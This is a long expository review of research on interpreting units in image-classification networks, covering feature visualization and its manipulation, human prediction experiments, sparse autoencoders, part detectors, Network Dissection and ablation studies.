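| Finished visualization | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

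On photographs, $A$ responds to feathers but not to donuts. But when someone optimises an image for $A$, starting from noise, $C$ stays at zero because no small change to the pixels will lift $F-100$ above zero. The optimisation can raise $A$ only through $D$, so it produces a donut.

Geirhos and colleagues repeated the circuit across the last layer, so that every unit had another unit's picture. With a small change, they could make a unit's picture show the Mona Lisa. Accuracy on ImageNet fell only slightly, from 69.1% to 68.7%, and the drop came from the few images that $E$ misclassified.

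Their second construction does not need $E$. Feature visualization usually drives a unit far beyond its response to any photograph. They therefore added a term to each unit in one layer of a ResNet-50, with a bias negative enough to keep the term at zero for every training photograph. The optimisation drives the unit past the level where the term stops being zero, and the term then determines the picture. All 512 units in the layer produced nearly the same picture, and the network's accuracy did not change.

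These networks prove that a unit's behaviour on photographs doesn't determine its picture. They are not evidence that ordinary training produces such circuits, and it's hard to see why it would, since nothing in training rewards a network for recognising visualizations. The obvious use would be deliberate deception, such as a company hiding something from an auditor, though Geirhos and colleagues say this may rarely be plausible. An auditor who read the weights into $A$, as Olah and colleagues did for their circuits, would probably notice the switch.

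Based on its logic alone, I think the second construction is more worrying for ordinary networks, because training constrains a unit only over the range of responses that photographs produce, and the visualizations come from outside that range.

 

### Do ordinary networks treat the pictures like photographs?

Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unmodified InceptionV1. If the picture for "cat" shows what the network looks for in cats, it should excite roughly the same units on its way through the network as a photograph of a cat does. They compared the responses of a whole layer to two images at a time, using rank correlation, and put the result on a scale:

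$$\frac{s_{\text{picture}}-s_{\text{different}}}{s_{\text{same}}-s_{\text{different}}}$$

Here $s_{\text{picture}}$ is the average similarity between a category's photographs and its visualization, $s_{\text{same}}$ is the similarity between two photographs of the same category, and $s_{\text{different}}$ is the similarity between photographs of different categories. For the category "cat", a value of 1 means that the visualization is as similar to a cat photograph as another cat photograph is, and a value of 0 means that it is no more similar than a photograph of an aeroplane is.

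The value was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization doesn't explain how networks process natural images.

That conclusion goes somewhat further than the test supports. Photographs of cats also have sofas and carpets in common, so part of $s_{\text{same}}$ comes from things a good visualization should leave out. The test also covers only the class units at the end of the network. The curve units in mixed3b have far fewer layers beneath them, and their pictures may be more faithful. Still, Olah and colleagues reported finding units for object parts in the middle layers. If the cat picture contained eyes and ears in a form the network recognises, those units should respond to it, and the similarity should be clearly above 0 in those layers.

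### What a maximum leaves open

Suppose optimisation could find the exact images that excite a unit most and least. Geirhos and colleagues proved that, for neural networks in general, someone who had these two images and the unit's responses to them still couldn't be guaranteed to predict its response to a new image, even approximately. They couldn't even be guaranteed to tell whether the response would be nearer the maximum or the minimum. The same holds for much simpler functions, including linear functions of more than one input.

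Let $w$ and $v$ be the evidence for a wheel and for windows, each between 0 and 1, and suppose two linear units compute $9w+v$ and $w+9v$. Each unit reaches its maximum of 10 when an image contains both parts and its minimum of 0 when it contains neither, so the pictures of the two units are identical and show windows and a wheel. But a photograph of a wheel alone gives 9 in the first unit and 1 in the second, so a picture that contains both parts doesn't show that the unit needs both to respond strongly.

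The proof concerns the worst case. For any unit, some other possible unit has the same extremes but behaves differently in between, though training may seldom produce such a unit. Researchers can also measure what happens in between, as Cammarata and colleagues did when they showed their curve units drawings of curves with many radii and orientations. Geirhos and colleagues suggest still using feature visualization, but to explore a network rather than to confirm a claim about it, and always together with other methods. They add that photographs aren't a complete safeguard, because others have shown how to manipulate a unit's top-activating images too.

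### Can people predict what a unit will do?

Even if the pictures mislead in the worst cases, they might still be informative about typical units. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* by asking people to predict the responses of InceptionV1's units. Participants saw reference images for a unit, then had to pick which of two new photographs strongly excited it. The reference images were either optimised images, made with the method of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, or photographs that activated the unit most strongly.

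With optimised images, people chose correctly 82% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With photographs they reached 92%, and their correct answers were almost four seconds faster. When they saw only one reference image, they scored 65% with optimised images and 73% with photographs. People who had worked with such networks did no better than people who hadn't. Replacing randomly chosen units with ones picked for their clear pictures didn't help much either, which weakens the objection that the experiment included too many obscure units.

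The photographs had one unfair advantage, because a participant who has seen nine birds on branches can correctly pick a tenth without knowing whether the bird or the branch excites the unit. Optimised images are meant to reveal which one does. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, therefore changed the task. They made two copies of a photograph that excited the unit and covered part of each with a plain square. They placed the square where it lowered the unit's response most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy with the stronger response. Someone who knows that the unit responds to birds should choose the copy in which the bird is still visible.

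| Reference images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Optimised images | 68% |
| Photographs, blurred photographs or a mixture | 66–67% |

People who saw no reference images still beat chance, perhaps by assuming that the main object matters. Optimised images raised accuracy by eight points, and ordinary photographs raised it by almost as much, even though this was the one task where optimised images should have had an edge. The experiment had more than 300 online participants, and the two lead researchers also took the test and found no large advantage for optimised images either.

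Larger networks haven't made this easier. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) ran the earlier task, with two different photographs, on 767 units from nine networks. The networks ranged from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million weights, to a ConvNeXt with 89 million, and some had trained on 400 million images. With photographs as references, people scored around 80% on every network. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, and people did slightly worse on ConvNeXt and the vision transformer.

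The same experiment showed that this understanding is narrow. In the standard task, the two test photographs come from the very top and bottom of the unit's range. For two versions of ResNet-50, the researchers made the task a little harder by taking the test photographs from the 99th and 1st percentiles instead. Scores with photographs as references fell sharply, and scores with optimised images fell almost to chance. The units' responses tapered off smoothly, with no separate cluster at the top, so the new test photographs probably didn't belong to a different mode of behaviour. This matters for the question of parts because most photographs of cars are not among the few that excite a car unit most.

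Defenders of the pictures can fairly answer that these participants had only the pictures and a few seconds to judge them, whereas Cammarata and colleagues spent months on ten curve units and sorted photographs across the whole range of responses. But few units are studied that closely. Even the quick test would need more than 200,000 answers, costing about $25,000, to cover the roughly 7,000 units of InceptionV1. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) have since replaced the participants with an automatic score that correlates well with the human results.

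All these experiments also assume that a single unit is the right thing to study, as Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel acknowledge. If networks spread their features over many units, a low score may be weak evidence about how understandable the features are.

### Several meanings in one unit

A polysemantic unit may respond to both cats and the fronts of cars, but its nine top photographs may all show cats, and its optimised image may show a cat or a confusing blend. Better pictures can't solve this if the cause is superposition, as with the car feature that InceptionV1 spreads over units for dogs. The feature then corresponds to a combination of units, and researchers have to find that combination before they can make a picture of the feature.

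The usual tool for this is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite a layer's responses as a sum of a few features. Let $x$ be the list of all units' responses at one position. The autoencoder approximates it as

$$x\approx b+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

where each direction $d_i$ is a fixed mixture of units and $f_i(x)\ge 0$ is the strength of feature $i$ in this image. There are usually several times as many features as units. Training minimises the error of the approximation plus a penalty, $\lambda\sum_i f_i(x)$, which pushes most of the strengths to zero.

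Suppose two units respond mainly to dogs, one to snouts and the other to floppy ears, and the autoencoder has a snout direction (1, 0), an ear direction (0, 1) and a car direction (0.7, 0.7). If a photograph gives the responses (1.4, 1.4), it could contain a snout and ears at strength 1.4 each, for a total of 2.8, or a car at strength 2. The penalty is lower for the car, so the autoencoder uses the car direction. This is correct if the two units rarely respond equally strongly to a dog. If they often do, the autoencoder will identify dogs as cars.

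Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied the method to the network's first five layers. Cammarata and colleagues had studied the network's curve units, but no unit responds to curves of certain orientations. Gorton found features for several of these orientations, each spread over several units, and confirmed them with the same kind of drawn curves.

Gorton also decomposed a unit that responds to curves in two very different orientations. It split into three features, one for each curve and a third that still responded to both. When Gorton raised the penalty $\lambda$, the feature for both curves weakened and the two single-curve features grew stronger. This supports the idea that two features shared the unit. It also shows that the features depend partly on a setting the researcher chooses. Gorton presents these results as examples rather than a systematic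 survey. Gorton later found that many features are spread across parts of a layer that the first autoencoders had treated separately.

Curves are not parts of objects, but *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* also examined the middle layers, using a type of sparse autoencoder that keeps only the 32 strongest features at each position. The features for left-facing and right-facing animals, mentioned earlier, connect to later features for dogs' fur and legs through a feature for animal faces in mixed4c. The step from faces to legs doesn't look like assembling parts, since a face is not part of a leg. The same paper reports that Gorton has also extracted interpretable features from polysemantic units in mixed5b, a layer close to the class scores, and traced a circuit into it from the previous layer.

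Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, found features that correspond more directly to parts. The network was a small ConvNeXt that distinguishes 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy, and the autoencoder split the 768 units of its last stage into 8,192 features. Among the ones that Sharma examined closely were these:

| Main pattern | Complication |
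|---|---|
| Struts between a biplane's wings | none noted |
| Windows of business jets | none noted |
| Windows of airliners | none noted |
| Rear landing gear | also responds near engines, and only on the Boeing 737 |
| Strut of the rear landing gear | also responds to areas of the fuselage and engine, and only on the Dash 8 |
| Cockpits of old warplanes | sometimes responds to the nose |

So some features have more than one meaning even after the split. Each landing-gear feature belongs to a single type of aircraft, so these features are not the reusable parts that the first view predicts. Sharma tested eight features by blurring the relevant part of the photograph and by setting the feature to zero inside the network, with random regions and random features as controls. The evidence for an aircraft's type was often spread over several regions and features.

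None of these results shows a network assembling an object from parts all the way to a class score. Gorton's features recover more of the curve circuit, and the mixed4b features add some support for the dog-head circuit. Sharma's features come from the stage just before the network averages over all positions, so later computation can add up the parts but can't use their locations. Features in an earlier layer might have depended on how the parts were arranged, but a list of last-stage features doesn't show whether they did.

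People usually name the new features, too, by looking at their top-activating images. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) warns that this works only when a feature responds to something in one place, and may fail for vision transformer features that depend on the wider image.

### Units that respond when something is missing

Most pictures of units show what raises a response. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, point out that a unit may depend just as much on what lowers it. They say that a unit encodes the absence of a concept, in the context of a given image, if adding the concept to that image reduces the unit's response:

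$$a_j(x\text{ with the concept}) < a_j(x\text{ without it})$$

Two weights are enough to build such a unit. Let $s$ be the response of a unit that detects features of an Irish setter, and $t$ the response of a unit that detects the snout of a Sussex spaniel. A unit with the weights 1 and −1 computes

$$a=\max(0,\,s-t)$$

The unit responds to a setter only if there is no spaniel snout. An image optimised to excite it will show a setter and no spaniel, but the image would look the same if the weight on $t$ were 0 and spaniel snouts had no effect. The photographs that activate the unit most have the same limitation. Both kinds of picture correctly show that the unit responds to setters, but neither shows that a spaniel snout prevents that response.

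The remedy is to reverse the optimisation and look for the image that makes $s-t$ as low as possible, measured before the network replaces negative values with zero. That image should show a spaniel's snout. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had already made such images in 2017, as Hesse and colleagues acknowledge, but not to find out what must be absent for a unit to respond.

Minimisation could also help show whether a unit depends on how parts are arranged. Images optimised to excite the toy car units from earlier are hard to tell apart, because both contain windows and wheels. Their minimum images should differ clearly. The arranged unit has negative weights for parts in the wrong half, so its lowest response comes from an overturned car, with wheels above windows. The loose unit has no negative weights, so its lowest response comes from any image without windows or wheels.

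Hesse and colleagues first checked that training can produce such units. They trained a very small network to tell whether an image contains a green pixel. The output for "no green pixel" learned positive weights for red and blue pixels and a negative weight for green. The patches that activated this output most contained no green, which appeared only in the patches that activated it least.

They then tested networks trained on ImageNet. For each unit in the last layer before the classifier, they took the 100 images that activated it most, pasted a 48-by-48-pixel patch into a random corner of each, and measured the unit's average response.

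| Network | No patch | Random patch | Least exciting patch | Most exciting patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 | 3.88 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 | −0.17 |

In ResNet-50, pasting in the patches that excited the units least cut their response by about five sixths, although the object was usually still in view. Random patches cut it by only about a ninth, so the pasted edges can't explain the drop. Something in the least exciting patches suppresses the units, but the experiment doesn't establish what. Someone still has to look at the patches and name what they share, and may get it wrong.

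Hesse and colleagues found that, among units that matter for particular categories, those that respond to one dog breed were often suppressed by features of a similar breed. For example, features of the Leonberger suppressed a Border Collie unit. The researchers show three examples and argue that the pattern is unlikely to be chance, given how many pairs of categories there are. It makes sense that the absence of a feature would matter most for telling similar categories apart, since a network can tell a setter from a car without checking that a spaniel's snout is missing.

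An unintended cue can also go unnoticed when a network relies on its absence. Hesse and colleagues trained networks to classify photographs of skin lesions in which every benign case, and no malignant one, had a coloured patch beside it. They applied a standard correction, which penalises a network for using the patch as evidence that a lesion is benign, and then moved the patches to the malignant cases. The corrected network recognised only 17% of those cases, apparently because it still treated the patch as evidence against "malignant". When they penalised that as well, the figure rose to 43%. This is still poor, but on photographs without patches the network now averaged 81%, the same as a network trained without them.

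### Testing a label on new images

If the problem is that people name units from pictures without checking the names, the natural response is to test each name as a hypothesis. Two methods from 2026 do this automatically, using programs that generate images from a description.

Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, work on the units just before the class scores.

1. They keep only units with a clear preference, meaning that the 99th percentile of a unit's responses is more than ten times its median.
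2. They take the 20 photographs that excite the unit most, crop each to the region responsible, and sort the crops into groups, so that a polysemantic unit can have several labels.
3. A model that scores how well words fit an image picks two labels for each group.
4. An image generator makes new pictures of each label. The activation rate is the share of these that excite the unit more than 99% of ordinary photographs do.

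One unit in a ResNet-18 had two plausible labels, roughly "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". Only 26% of the generated images of beards activated it, compared with 98% of those of curly coats. Someone who had looked only at the photographs that activated the unit most might have accepted both labels.

On ResNet-50, labels from this method had an average activation rate of 86%, compared with 58% for the best earlier method. The comparison favors this method because Ji and colleagues discard labels with low activation rates and then average over the rest. Without the checking step, the figure was 73%, which is probably a fairer measure of how good the proposed labels are. For the earlier methods, around half of the images that fit a unit's published label would not strongly activate the unit.

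*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses generated images to improve a unit's label. A language model sees a list of labels, each with the unit's average response to generated images of it, and proposes a new label. The generator makes five images of the new label, the program adds the unit's average response to the list, and the cycle repeats ten times. In one case the label started as "pool table" and ended as "weightlifting", which excited the unit more. About a quarter of the concepts found this way were missing from the fixed word lists that other methods use.

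A generated picture of weightlifting contains a barbell, but also arms and probably a gym, so a strong response doesn't show which of them the unit is responding to. Zaigrajew and colleagues therefore added a second test. They use an image-editing program to remove only the labelled thing from a scene, then measure how far the response falls. The two tests complement each other, but both depend on programs that have their own biases. When Ji and colleagues applied their method to a network for satellite images, which their generator reproduces poorly, the average activation rate fell to 75%.

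Even a verified label for a unit doesn't show whether the classifier uses that unit. Ji and colleagues tested this by setting a ResNet-50 unit for cats' eyes to zero, and accuracy fell mainly for cats and their relatives.

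## Whether expected parts have detectors and whether decisions depend on them

The label that Ji and colleagues gave their cat-eye unit still fit when they tested it on new images, and removing the unit lowered the classifier's accuracy on cats. One such case doesn't show how many of the parts on a designer's list have a detector, or how often a classifier's answers depend on them. To find out, researchers need photographs in which people have outlined the parts, so that a program can compare every unit with every wheel, leg and beak. Two groups did this on a large scale, and both also removed units to see what the network lost.

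### 256 units and 105 parts

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues used PASCAL-Part, a collection of photographs with the parts of objects marked pixel by pixel. They merged labels such as the left and right wheels of a car and dropped parts that were very small or very rare, which left 105 parts from 16 kinds of object. A cat's head and a cow's head counted as two parts. Their main network was a version of AlexNet trained first on ImageNet and then on PASCAL photographs, where it learned to classify the object inside a given box. Its fifth and last convolutional layer has 256 units.

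They turned each unit into a detector for each part:

1. Every local peak in the unit's feature map counts as a detection, and the height of the peak is its strength.
2. The detection starts out as the unit's receptive field, which in the fifth layer covers most of the object. A regression, fitted separately for each pair of unit and part, moves and reshapes this square into a box where the part should be.
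3. The detection is correct if the area that the box shares with a real example of the part is at least 40% of the area that the two cover together.
4. The unit's score is its average precision. This measure ranks all detections by strength and rewards a detector for finding many real examples before it raises false alarms. A perfect detector scores 100%.

Several units may each respond to a different view of the same part, so the researchers also searched for the best combination of units. They used a genetic algorithm that started with 200 random selections of units. Over 100 rounds, it kept, mixed and slightly altered the selections that worked best.

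The regression and combining units both raised scores considerably. Averaged over the 105 parts, the best single unit scored 6.1% without the regression and 19.0% with it, and the best combination of units scored 24.2%. Using all 256 units at once gave only 9.2%, because most of them added false alarms.

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues counted a part as having a detector if the best combination of units scored above 30%, and 34 of the 105 parts passed. When they ignored false alarms and required only that a combination find more than half of the real examples, 71 passed. Many parts therefore have units that usually respond when the part is present but also respond to much else.

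The results for individual parts suggest that even 34 may be too many. The table gives average precision in per cent.

| Part | Best unit, first layer | Best unit, fifth layer | Best combination, fifth layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body of a bottle | 73.0 | 81.0 | 87.3 |
| Torso of a horse | 48.7 | 65.2 | 72.3 |
| Torso of a cow | 43.1 | 65.2 | 78.8 |
| Wheel of a bicycle | 14.2 | 57.1 | 63.2 |
| Head of a cat | 16.8 | 53.9 | 59.1 |
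| Head of a person | 6.6 | 58.2 | 58.2 |
| Ear of a horse | 0.9 | 6.1 | 6.6 |
| Eye of a cat | 0.6 | 4.3 | 5.6 |
| Foot of a person | 0.4 | 1.6 | 2.6 |

A first-layer unit in AlexNet takes input from 11 by 11 pixels and responds to something like an edge or a patch of colour. It can't detect a cow's torso, yet one such unit scored 43.1% on torsos, well above the threshold. This is probably because the researchers cropped each photograph to the object and stretched it to a fixed size, so a cow's torso is nearly always in the same place. One of the regression's inputs is the position of the response, so it can predict the torso's box from almost any response near the middle. Without the regression, first-layer units scored zero on torsos.

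So a high score for a large part is weak evidence of a detector. The scores for wheels and heads are stronger evidence, because first-layer units scored badly on them and fifth-layer units scored well. For people's heads, one unit did as well as any combination the search found. Some units also detected the wheels of both cars and bicycles, which is the kind of reusable part that Olah and colleagues' view predicts.

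Most small parts had no detector, and across all parts the correlation between a part's size and its score was 0.7. The lack of small-part detectors may be partly a limitation of AlexNet, since Ji and colleagues found their cat-eye unit in ResNet-50.

The training task also matters. An AlexNet trained only to classify ImageNet photographs averaged 23.2% with the best combinations, close to the main network's 24.2%, but one trained to recognise scenes averaged 18.1%. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues conclude that a network learns parts to the degree that its task needs them.

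### Why ten photographs flatter a unit

PASCAL-Part has no labels for door handles or bicycle spokes, so a unit might respond to a part that the dataset doesn't label. The researchers therefore also had two expert annotators inspect the units. For each of the 256 units and each of the 16 kinds of object, one annotator saw the ten photographs of that object that the unit responded to most strongly, with the areas it responded to highlighted. The annotator decided whether the highlights covered the same thing in at least seven of the ten, and if so, what it was.

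For each kind of object, an average of 7% of the units, or about 18, matched a part. Another 3% matched something in the background, such as grass or road. About 10% matched something else, such as a colour, a piece of a part or several parts together. The rest, nearly four fifths, matched nothing the annotators could name.

This method matched 59 of the 105 annotated parts to a unit, compared with 34 by average precision. Part of the difference comes from using only ten photographs. The annotators also named 29 parts that PASCAL-Part doesn't label, including the grill of a car and the spokes of a bicycle.

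A unit that responds to dark, round shapes might give 1,000 clear responses across a collection of photographs, 300 to wheels and 700 to headlamps, shadows and drain covers. If large, sharp wheels excite it most, nine of its ten strongest responses could be to wheels. Someone who saw only those ten photographs would probably call it a wheel detector, even though most of its responses are to other things. The ten photographs also wouldn't show the wheels that the unit missed. Average precision accounts for both the false responses and the missed wheels.

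The annotators also saw only one kind of object at a time, so they could not see what else a unit responded to. One unit responded to wheels in photographs of cars, legs in photographs of cows and paws in photographs of cats. It was given a part label for each, though it is hardly a detector of any of them. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers overestimated how well units match parts because they looked at only a few strong responses.

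### Removing units one at a time

To find out which units the network's answers depend on, the researchers set one unit's feature map to zero and ran the rest of the network as usual. If $s_i$ is the score for the correct object in photograph $i$, and $s_i^{\,j}$ is the score without unit $j$, the unit's importance for that kind of object is the average drop over its photographs $I$:

$$\delta_j=\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i\in I}\bigl(s_i-s_i^{\,j}\bigr)$$

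A unit counted as important if its $\delta_j$ was more than twice the standard deviation of $\delta_j$ across all 256 units. On average, 9 units met this threshold for each kind of object, and 7 met it for cars.

That number is weaker evidence than it seems, because if the 256 values followed a bell curve around zero, about six would pass by definition. Removing units in groups gives better evidence. The average score with all units in place was 69.2. Removing the nine or so important units lowered it by 48.6, and removing the other 247 or so lowered it by 28.8. The average drop per unit was more than 40 times as large for the important units.

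The annotators had matched 40% of these important units to a part, compared with 7% of all units. Another 30% matched something else, mostly pieces of parts or several parts together, and only 18% matched nothing. This is good evidence that the network uses parts, but like the ablation of the imagined car classifiers, it doesn't show whether the network's decisions depend on how the parts are arranged.

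Only 4% of the important units matched something in the background, but the study provides little evidence about whether networks use unintended cues outside the object. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues gave the network only the box around each object with a narrow margin, both when they trained it on PASCAL and when they tested it, so there was little road or grass for any unit to respond to. They chose this setting, along with photographs that the network had already trained on, to give part detectors the best chance of appearing.

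### Covering up the parts

Removing a unit tests how much the network relies on that unit. To test how much it relies on a part, the researchers instead used the PASCAL-Part outlines to blank out one part of the photograph at a time. They then computed the same average drop in score, with $s_i^{\,j}$ now standing for the score when part $j$ is missing.

Classification suffered most when cars were missing their doors or wheels, buses their windows, and cats their heads. The torso mattered more for horses and cows, and only the wheels mattered much for bicycles. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues suggest that the network relies on parts that the training photographs usually show. For example, photographs of pets are often close-ups of the face, and other vehicles often hide the wheels of a bus.

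A part's importance also depends on which categories the network has to distinguish. In the *HullProbe* experiment on types of car, swapping the wheels had almost no effect. In the experiment discussed here, the alternatives were cats, bottles and aeroplanes, and wheels were among the most useful parts for recognising a car.

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues found a correlation of 0.65 between how much the network depends on a part and how well its units detect that part. They read this as confirmation that networks learn detectors for the parts that help them most. But blanking out a torso removes far more of the animal than blanking out an ear, and the drop in score had a correlation of 0.87 with the part's size. Size in turn had a correlation of 0.7 with detection. A standard formula estimates what remains of the first correlation among parts of equal size:

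$$\frac{0.65-0.87\times 0.70}{\sqrt{(1-0.87^2)(1-0.70^2)}}\approx 0.12$$

Most of the relationship seems to come from part size, though this is approximate because the published figures are rounded. A handful of exceptions give the researchers' conclusion better support. Bicycle and motorcycle wheels and people's heads are fairly small, at around a fifth of the object, yet their detectors score around 60%.

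Blanking out a part also leaves its outline. A network could still recognise a bicycle's blanked-out wheels by their round shape, so the test may underestimate the importance of wheels. It may also overestimate the importance of some parts, since an unfamiliar patch can itself confuse a network, as Singla and Feizi feared. Newer networks are probably less affected by blanked-out parts. *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion in Visual Recognition Tasks?*, a 2024 comparison on photographs of partly hidden objects, found modern convolutional networks more accurate than earlier ones, and vision transformers more accurate still. A smaller drop in a newer network could therefore mean that it relies less on the part, or only that it is less affected by blanked-out areas in general.

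### Network Dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, compared individual units with many more kinds of label, without using regression or combining units. They merged several collections of labelled photographs, including PASCAL-Part, into one called Broden, which covers 1,197 concepts. Of these, 234 are parts, and the others are objects, scenes, materials, textures and colours.

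For each unit, they found the response level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all the photographs. They enlarged the feature map to the size of the photograph, marked the area above that level, and measured how well this area matched the labelled area for every concept. If $a_u(x,p)$ is the response of unit $u$ at position $p$ of photograph $x$, $t_u$ is the response level, and $L_c(x)$ is the area labelled with concept $c$, the match is

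$$\mathrm{IoU}_{u,c}=\frac{\sum_x \bigl|\{p: a_u(x,p)>t_u\}\cap L_c(x)\bigr|}{\sum_x \bigl|\{p: a_u(x,p)>t_u\}\cup L_c(x)\bigr|}$$

IoU stands for "intersection over union", the shared area divided by the combined area. Suppose a unit marks 1,000 pixels, the wheels in the collection cover 4,000, and 500 pixels belong to both. The combined area is 4,500 pixels, so the IoU is about 11%. Each unit takes the name of the concept with the highest IoU, if that IoU is above 4%.

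Bau and colleagues tested whether almost anything would match some concept, given a threshold of only 4% and 1,197 concepts to choose from. They used a rotation to replace the 256 responses in AlexNet's last convolutional layer with 256 random mixtures of them. A rotation loses no information, so a network that undoes it in the next step gives exactly the same answers as before. The mixtures matched 80% fewer concepts than the units did, so the match between units and concepts is a real property of the units that training produced.

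For last-layer units that people could interpret, human raters accepted 71% of the automatic names and 91% of the names that other people had written.

### Snow, mountains, houses and trees

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, applied the method to a VGG-16 that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, such as kitchens, airfields and ski resorts. A segmentation program, rather than people, marked the concepts this time, and the response level was set to include the top 1% of positions. The 512 units of the last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Two layers earlier, the units matched 28 kinds of object and 25 parts.

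A unit with a low IoU can still be a useful detector. One unit matched aeroplanes, although the training labels included no objects. Its IoU was only 9.0%, but it separated ImageNet's aeroplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

Some of the 22 part matches may be to something like "top half of a bed", which a designer wouldn't list as a component. The program could mark 335 kinds of object and 1,452 parts, but the researchers had added four artificial "parts" for each kind of object: the top, bottom, left and right halves of its box. If they did this for all 335 kinds, these halves make up 1,340 of the 1,452 parts.

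The measure also penalizes real parts because they are small. A unit always marks 1% of all positions. If a part covers only 0.02% of them, even a unit that ranks every example above everything else reaches an IoU of 0.02/1, or 2%, and fails the 4% test. In pictures 224 pixels wide, a part must cover an average of at least about 20 pixels per photograph to pass, and door handles cover too little, however good their detector is.

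The researchers then removed units and measured how accurately the network could tell one kind of scene from all the others, on a test where guessing would score 50%. For ski resorts, the four units whose individual removal lowered accuracy the most matched snow, mountains, houses and trees.

| Units kept in the last convolutional layer | Ski resorts against other scenes | All 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|
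| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All but the 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not given |
| All but the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Four of the 512 units account for more than half of the network's advantage over guessing on ski resorts, and 20 account for nearly all of it. Without those 20 units, the network still does almost as well on scenes overall, so removing them doesn't cause general damage. To avoid choosing units that seemed important only by chance, Bau and colleagues ranked them on training photographs and measured the effect of removing them on other photographs. The ski resort result is typical. Across all 365 scenes, removing the 20 most important units for a scene left an average accuracy of 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered accuracy by only 3.6 points.

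This is some of the clearest evidence that a network's answers depend on units with recognisable meanings, but it is about scenes and the objects in them. People often cite it to support the idea that networks build objects from parts, which relies on an analogy between the snow and trees in a ski resort and the wheels of a car. The analogy may fail because an object's parts have a fixed layout and the contents of a ski resort don't.

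The balance of object and part detectors in scene networks supports the same conclusion. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) had people interpret the units of an AlexNet trained on scenes. Of the 256 units in its last convolutional layer, people labeled 114 as objects and 16 as parts. To show that object classification likewise depends on part detectors, researchers would have to remove the part units from a network that classifies objects and see which objects it can no longer identify.

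### What removing a unit can miss

The most common objection to ablation is redundancy. Suppose two units both detect wheels, with responses $w_1$ and $w_2$ of 0 or 1, and the next layers compute

$$1-\max(0,\;1-w_1-w_2)$$

For a photograph with a wheel, the result stays at 1 if either unit is removed and falls to 0 only if both are. Removing one unit at a time would therefore suggest that neither matters, even though the network relies completely on wheels.

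Ordinary training encourages a network to store copies of the same information in several units. Dropout, a common technique, silences a random share of the units at every training step, so the network learns not to depend on any one of them. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) argues that a network can withstand dropout by copying information to just enough units. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) found that applying dropout to AlexNet's last convolutional layer greatly reduced the damage from removing any one of its units. A small drop in accuracy after removing a wheel unit may therefore reflect the training method and be weak evidence that the network doesn't rely on wheels.

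*Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability* (2026) separates a unit's relevance to the category from how easily other units can replace it. A unit can carry a lot of information about cars and still be easy to replace. In a small trial with a ConvNeXt, using a local measure to choose which units to remove preserved accuracy better than using relevance to the category, in all three training runs.

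Redundancy is less of a problem when researchers remove units in groups, as in the ski-resort experiment, but this still assumes that each function belongs to a particular set of units. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, looked for separate functions in mixtures of units instead. In one small network that had learned several tasks, removing single units never damaged one task while sparing another, and their index of selective damage was 0.00. Removing suitable mixtures raised the index to 0.47, which shows that a function can be separable even when no unit is devoted to it. That network didn't classify images, however. In vision models, they separated the content of a picture from its style and judged the result by which pictures the mixtures grouped together, so the method has not yet shown anything about parts.

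Ablation can also exaggerate how much a decision depends on a unit. If a unit's response normally lies between 5 and 7, setting it to zero gives the next layer a value it has never received, and the network's answer may change for that reason alone. Morcos and colleagues compared two replacement values in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. Setting feature maps to their average did more damage than setting them to zero. Many units output zero on most photographs, so a constant average is more unusual for them than zero. Zero seems a reasonable choice for such units, though perhaps not for ones that are nearly always active.

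### Do selective units matter more?

Morcos and colleagues raised a more direct challenge to the study of single units. They measured how strongly each unit favours one category. If $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average response to its favourite category and $\mu_{-\max}$ its average response to all the others, its selectivity is

$$\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{-\max}}$$

A unit that responds only to cars scores 1, and a unit that responds equally to everything scores 0. The researchers then removed units one by one and measured how much the network's overall performance dropped. If the network relies mostly on units with clear meanings, removing the selective units should reduce performance the most.

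In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, removing selective units did no more damage than removing unselective ones. In the CIFAR-10 network, selective units mattered less than others (correlation −0.43), though nearly all of this effect came from the early layers. Morcos and colleagues concluded that methods based on highly selective units, including optimised images, may be misleading.

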